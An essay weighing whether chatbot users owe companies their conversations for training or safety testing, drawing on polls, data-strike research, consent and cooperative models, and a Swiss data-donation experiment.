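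If users have a duty to contribute unless they have a good reason not to, a trivial dislike of the company doesn't excuse them. Defenders of conscientious objection usually ask whether the belief is sincere and serious, and whether refusing will harm anyone else. A pharmacist who won't fill a prescription may leave a patient without medicine. A user who withholds her chats rarely does comparable harm, since the company can ask other people or pay for a substitute. A serious moral objection should therefore be enough, even if the company thinks it is mistaken. The main exception is a dangerous error that only the user has noticed, which she can report without contributing anything else.

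Her objection is also reasonable if the company hasn't decided what it will use the data for. Raj and colleagues mention the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona, whose members gave DNA to researchers without being properly told how the researchers might use it later. People in that position can't judge in advance whether they will object to those uses, and neither can a user who agrees to "improve the model".

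### Refusing to speed up AI

Another user may think that companies are developing AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Many Americans at least agree that AI is developing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 percent of adults said so, while 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure, 63 percent, from February.

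People can also want AI to slow down to protect jobs or the environment, so neither result shows that most Americans fear a catastrophe. But they do worry about losing control of AI. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and as many want it to protect workers. According to Ortutay and Sanders, only about half think it is highly important for the government to promote innovation, and even some AI company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

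On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. If every user had a duty to contribute, a supporter of this lawsuit who used a chatbot at work would have to contribute to the development she wanted the court to block.

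She may be wrong about the danger, and opinion polls can't settle whether she is. On Cullity's account of fair play, it matters whether she actually gains from the scheme, whatever she believes. But nobody can yet tell her with confidence that she will gain, and she has a serious reason to think she won't.

A critic could fairly say that she is pursuing her goal inconsistently if she pays $20 a month for the chatbot, because that $240 a year probably does more to speed up AI than her chats do. But this inconsistency doesn't oblige her to contribute her chats. She may also find it hard to give up the chatbot. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on people who try to give up a technology, some of whom describe their efforts in the language of addiction, including withdrawal and relapse. Someone who depends on a chatbot for her job can reasonably start with the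 part she can easily refuse.

A more common reply is that one person's refusal won't slow AI down. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) agree in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* that these systems use too much data for one person acting alone to affect them. But if one person's chats are too few to slow AI down, they are usually too few to make it safer, so the company can't dismiss her refusal as trivial and still insist that her contribution is important. She may also care about what she takes part in, apart from its effects, as Katie did.

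Someone who wants slower AI development can still support safety work, just as someone who wants fewer cars on the road can still support brake tests. Models already in use can give dangerous advice, and finding those faults helps people whatever happens to the next model.

A user still has some reason to be cautious about contributing, because a company that finds faults sooner may release its next model sooner. She would have more reason to contribute if the company promised to delay a release when tests went badly. The privacy settings currently don't let her contribute to safety work alone, so she can't refuse other uses of her data without refusing that one too.

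### Withholding data together

Many people refusing together might change a company's behavior when one person's refusal can't. In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data until the company meets their demands. These might include better privacy, a share of the profits or, in this case, a promise to use conversations only for safety.

In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products based on what people have liked before. The simulated strikers deleted their histories and kept using the service as guests. Everyone else got recommendations from a model trained without the strikers' data. The researchers varied the number of strikers and tried both random groups and groups with something in common, such as an interest in documentaries. They also compared strikes with boycotts, in which people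 also stop using the service.

A moderately sized strike could lower the accuracy of recommendations to that of the best systems of 1999, but it would still require many people. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put the number needed to cripple Netflix's recommendations at 30 percent of its users, or about 55 million subscribers.

Chatbot users would find it easier to strike than film viewers. In the simulations the strikers themselves suffered most, because the system no longer knew their tastes, whereas a chatbot user who turns training off gets the same chatbot as before. Her company would also feel the strike less. Most of what a chatbot knows comes from other material, and more data of the same kind brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error on some task is proportional to

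n^(−0.1),

where n is the number of conversations it has learned from. If 30 percent of the conversations disappear, the error rises by a factor of 0.7^(−0.1), or about 4 percent. If 90 percent disappear, it rises by about 26 percent. On these assumptions a strike would need most users before the company noticed much.

The strikers could have more effect by donating their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer, a tactic that Vincent and Hecht (2021) examine in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*. On the same curve, another 90,000 conversations would cut the error of a small developer with 10,000 by about 21 percent, while losing them would barely affect a company with 100 million. A better model may still fail to win customers if its developer lacks money or people find switching too much trouble.

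Users could also deliberately contribute false data, for instance by giving bad replies a thumbs-up. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which corrupting 3 percent or less of the training data noticeably changed how a classifier behaved. But such sabotage is much harder to justify than refusing, because it deceives the company and could harm people who rely on the system for medical advice or to block abuse.

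Unlike free riders, strikers are willing to contribute on fair terms, and they say what those terms are. A user who would keep data sharing off whatever the company offered can't defend the refusal as a strike. Strikers also owe something to the people a successful strike would affect. Nurses on strike usually keep the emergency room open, and users could likewise keep reporting dangerous errors while withholding everything else.

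### Does refusing make models less representative?

If people who worry about AI all refuse, companies will learn mostly from people who aren't worried. The two groups may use chatbots differently. A skeptical user might challenge a doubtful answer that an enthusiast would accept, and without her conversations, a company could miss the model's tendency to give confident but unfounded answers when challenged.

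This is a real drawback, and a strike by people who have something in common would make it worse. If the speakers of one small language withheld their chats, the model would do worse in their language and about as well in every other, so they would mostly hurt one another. They may still have good reasons to strike, but they should take that harm into account.

A few refusals by principled objectors don't make a sample unrepresentative. Müller cites a review by Kho and colleagues of research on medical records, which traced the problem to lasting differences in social groups' willingness to take part. A company that wants a representative sample should therefore find out which groups decline and why. If older people refuse because they don't trust the filter, the company can improve it or let someone they trust inspect it. The company can't learn this from a default that includes everyone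 who hasn't found the opt-out setting.

### Four ways to change the terms

Müller would replace the uniform duty to share health records with what he calls civic responsibility. Under a uniform duty, a committee decides which projects deserve everyone's data, and it may choose projects that the contributors oppose. If a project harms someone, they have little reason to feel responsible, since they had no say. Müller wants citizens to debate which projects to support and then act according to their roles. In a pandemic, a patient might share records with a project that predicts infections and withhold them from one that is unimportant or dangerous. Scientists would have to avoid reckless projects, and governments would have to protect the data.

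He suggests doing this through consent systems that let people read about each project, ask questions, and agree or withdraw. With such a system for chatbots, the woman whose father has Parkinson's disease could help with a project on medication errors and refuse one on advertising copy. A nurse might have a responsibility to report faulty answers while leaving her patients out of the reports.

Müller's proposal is a good answer to people who object to a particular purpose, and it counts refusing a bad project as responsible conduct. But it requires a lot of attention, and someone who gets 50 requests a year will probably stop reading them. It also does little about bargaining power, because a company can describe its projects candidly and still offer poor terms for all of them.

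He does allow for a real duty in a few cases. Besides four safeguards against risk, he requires that every citizen be able to use the resulting system and knowledge without legal or economic barriers, that the developers be open about how they use the data, and that nobody reuse it for another purpose without consent. A chatbot that people have to pay for, built on findings the company keeps secret, would fail the access and openness conditions.

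Consent to a project covers the data, but a model trained on that data can outlast the project. In their commentary *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship*, Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran (2026) argue that rules for health data don't go far enough, because an ordinary study produces findings, whereas training produces a model that others can sell and use anywhere. A model trained at a hospital that treats sepsis aggressively will learn that hospital's habits and may give poor advice at a hospital that works differently. They ask who is responsible for a model trained on data from five health systems and used in 50.

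It proposes four minimum requirements for clinical AI: developers must document where the training data came from, test the model at other institutions before using it there, and watch for changes in medical practice that make it less reliable, and someone must remain accountable for the model throughout its life. For chatbots, similar rules could require a company to record which models learned from contributed conversations and to answer for what those models did later. Such rules would reassure a user who worries that a company will sell what it learned from her for some other use. They would not help someone who thinks the company shouldn't build the model at all, and they would give users no say in the terms.

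The European Union's Data Governance Act, adopted in 2022, provides a legal framework for data altruism, which it defines as sharing data voluntarily for purposes of general interest, such as health care or scientific research, with no reward beyond compensation for the donor's costs. Under the act as adopted, an organization that registers to collect such data must be a nonprofit and legally independent of any for-profit business. It must also keep records of who uses the data and why, report on its work every year, and make it easy for people to withdraw consent.

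Chatbot companies couldn't register, but users could donate copies of their conversations to a registered organization, which might then let several developers test their models on those conversations. This would meet the objections to secrecy and to one company's exclusive control. But it would depend entirely on generosity, so the donors would probably be unrepresentative. Each donor would also act alone, with no power to demand more than the law provides.

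A data cooperative would give users that power, because its members would govern it and bargain as a group. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose something similar. Groups of people, including chatbot users, would appoint a trusted organization to negotiate with AI companies over how the companies may use the data, what they must report and what they pay. Vincent, Prewitt and Li urge AI safety advocates to support the idea because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They also expect it to produce better data, since people take more care over a project they have a stake in.

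One obstacle is antitrust law, which can treat people who agree on terms for selling something as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that such groups are legal. Another is that users may have less leverage than workers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how Hollywood's writers won a contract in 2023 that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from using AI-written text to reduce their pay. But according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), even that contract left open whether studios may train models on the writers' work. The writers could stop production by going on strike, whereas most chatbot users can threaten only to withhold data that the company could partly replace.

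A cooperative would also have to settle disagreements among its members. If 60 percent voted to allow training on their chats, the other 40 percent would need a right to stay out. Otherwise, a new committee would be deciding for them. Nobody in the cooperative could consent for the woman's brother, either.

### What people agree to when someone asks

A Swiss experiment suggests that many people will contribute if they consider the purpose worthwhile. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) used Apertus, an open model developed by two Swiss universities, to build a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming Swiss ballot initiatives. After asking it two or three questions, participants decided whether to donate their anonymized conversation to help train an open-source model. Of the 205 people in the final sample, 188 (91.7 percent) agreed.

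The researchers expected people to donate more often if they saw a label explaining the model or a dashboard for setting conditions on the use of their data. Neither made a detectable difference, and agreement ranged only from 90.0 to 93.3 percent across the four versions. But of the 102 people who saw the dashboard, about 68 percent allowed academic research only, and 60 percent wanted the data deleted once the research had served its purpose. Nearly three-quarters would share the full conversation, so most of them cared more about who would use it and for how long than about how much they shared.

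The donation was simulated, and the researchers stored no conversations, though participants learned this only afterward. The researchers also recruited about half the sample through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts, and they excluded 86 of the 291 people who started, nearly all because they didn't finish. Even if all 86 had refused, 65 percent of the 291 would have agreed. A bigger problem is that participants were giving a few questions about a ballot to a Swiss noncommercial project, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would give a commercial company a conversation about a sick parent. In written comments, about one in six said the data wasn't personal.

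Older participants were less willing to donate and more educated ones were more willing, so even a very high rate of agreement can leave some bias.

Being willing to contribute is different from feeling obliged to. About half of the 2,069 Americans in the survey by Raj and colleagues denied that people have an ethical obligation to share their health information with researchers. People aged 50 and over were less likely than younger people to accept any obligation. So were people in better health, perhaps because they have received less care and feel they owe less, though the survey didn't test this.

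Respondents also wanted to be notified when university researchers used their information. The average strength of this wish was 3.43 out of 4 for identified information and 2.77 for de-identified information. About two-thirds were fairly or very concerned about a case in which executives at the Sloan Kettering cancer hospital used its data for their own startup. The researchers suggest that a patient's electronic record could list the studies her information had contributed to. They also warn that the phrase "ethical obligation" may have sounded intrusive to some people who would gladly help.

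The two surveys asked about different things in different countries, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the results are consistent with the possibility that many people who reject a duty would still agree to a good request.

### An offer that a company could test

A chatbot company could test such a request by inviting a random sample of users to contribute ten of their recent conversations, also picked at random. Each user could read the ten and remove any she wanted to keep private, and the company would record how many she removed. A user who had talked about her father, for example, could leave out everything about him and contribute the rest. Anyone who ignored the invitation would contribute nothing and get the same service.

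| Term | Objection it addresses | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Leaving a default on isn't agreement | Survey contributors to see whether they know what they agreed to |
| Safety use only | The purpose is open-ended and may speed up AI | Inspect the logs of every program that opened the conversations |
| Independent review | The company judges its own conduct | Confirm that the reviewers can stop a test and publish without the company's approval |
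| Published results | Users can't tell whether their data helped | Compare the published faults with the reviewers' own records |
| Deletion after 12 months | Stored chats become easier to trace and steal | Plant invented conversations among the real ones and search for them after the deadline |

"Safety use only" would have to mean that the company replays the conversations to test new models and never trains on them. This would also make the deletion date meaningful, because no model would have learned from the conversations. In its published results, the company should state which faults it fixed, which it left and whether any of them delayed a release, so that people who fear a reckless pace can see whether testing ever slows development.

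The company wouldn't need many volunteers. If 30,000 people gave ten conversations each, it would have 300,000, enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If only 1 percent of those invited agreed, it would have to invite 3 million people, about a third of 1 percent of ChatGPT's users. Without reading anyone's chats, it could compare those who agreed with those who didn't by language, country and how often they use the chatbot. It could then invite more people from groups that had mostly declined.

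These terms wouldn't satisfy everyone. A person who opposes all work on advanced AI could still decline, since better tests help a company improve its product. Some contributors would overlook a remark about a relative that they should have removed. And people who use chatbots mainly for private matters might remove so much that the company would learn little about such conversations.

To test the offer, the company could show half of the invited users these terms and the other half its usual request to help improve the model, and require both groups to opt in. It could then compare how many people agreed and who they were. The reviewers would also count the serious faults in the volunteers' conversations that employees and paid testers had missed. If there were hardly any, the company would have little safety reason to ask users for their conversations. If there were many, and enough people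 had agreed, it could do this work without using anyone's chats by default. The company would have its best argument for asking more of people if the volunteers' conversations were valuable but too few people from some groups agreed, even after it had met their objections.
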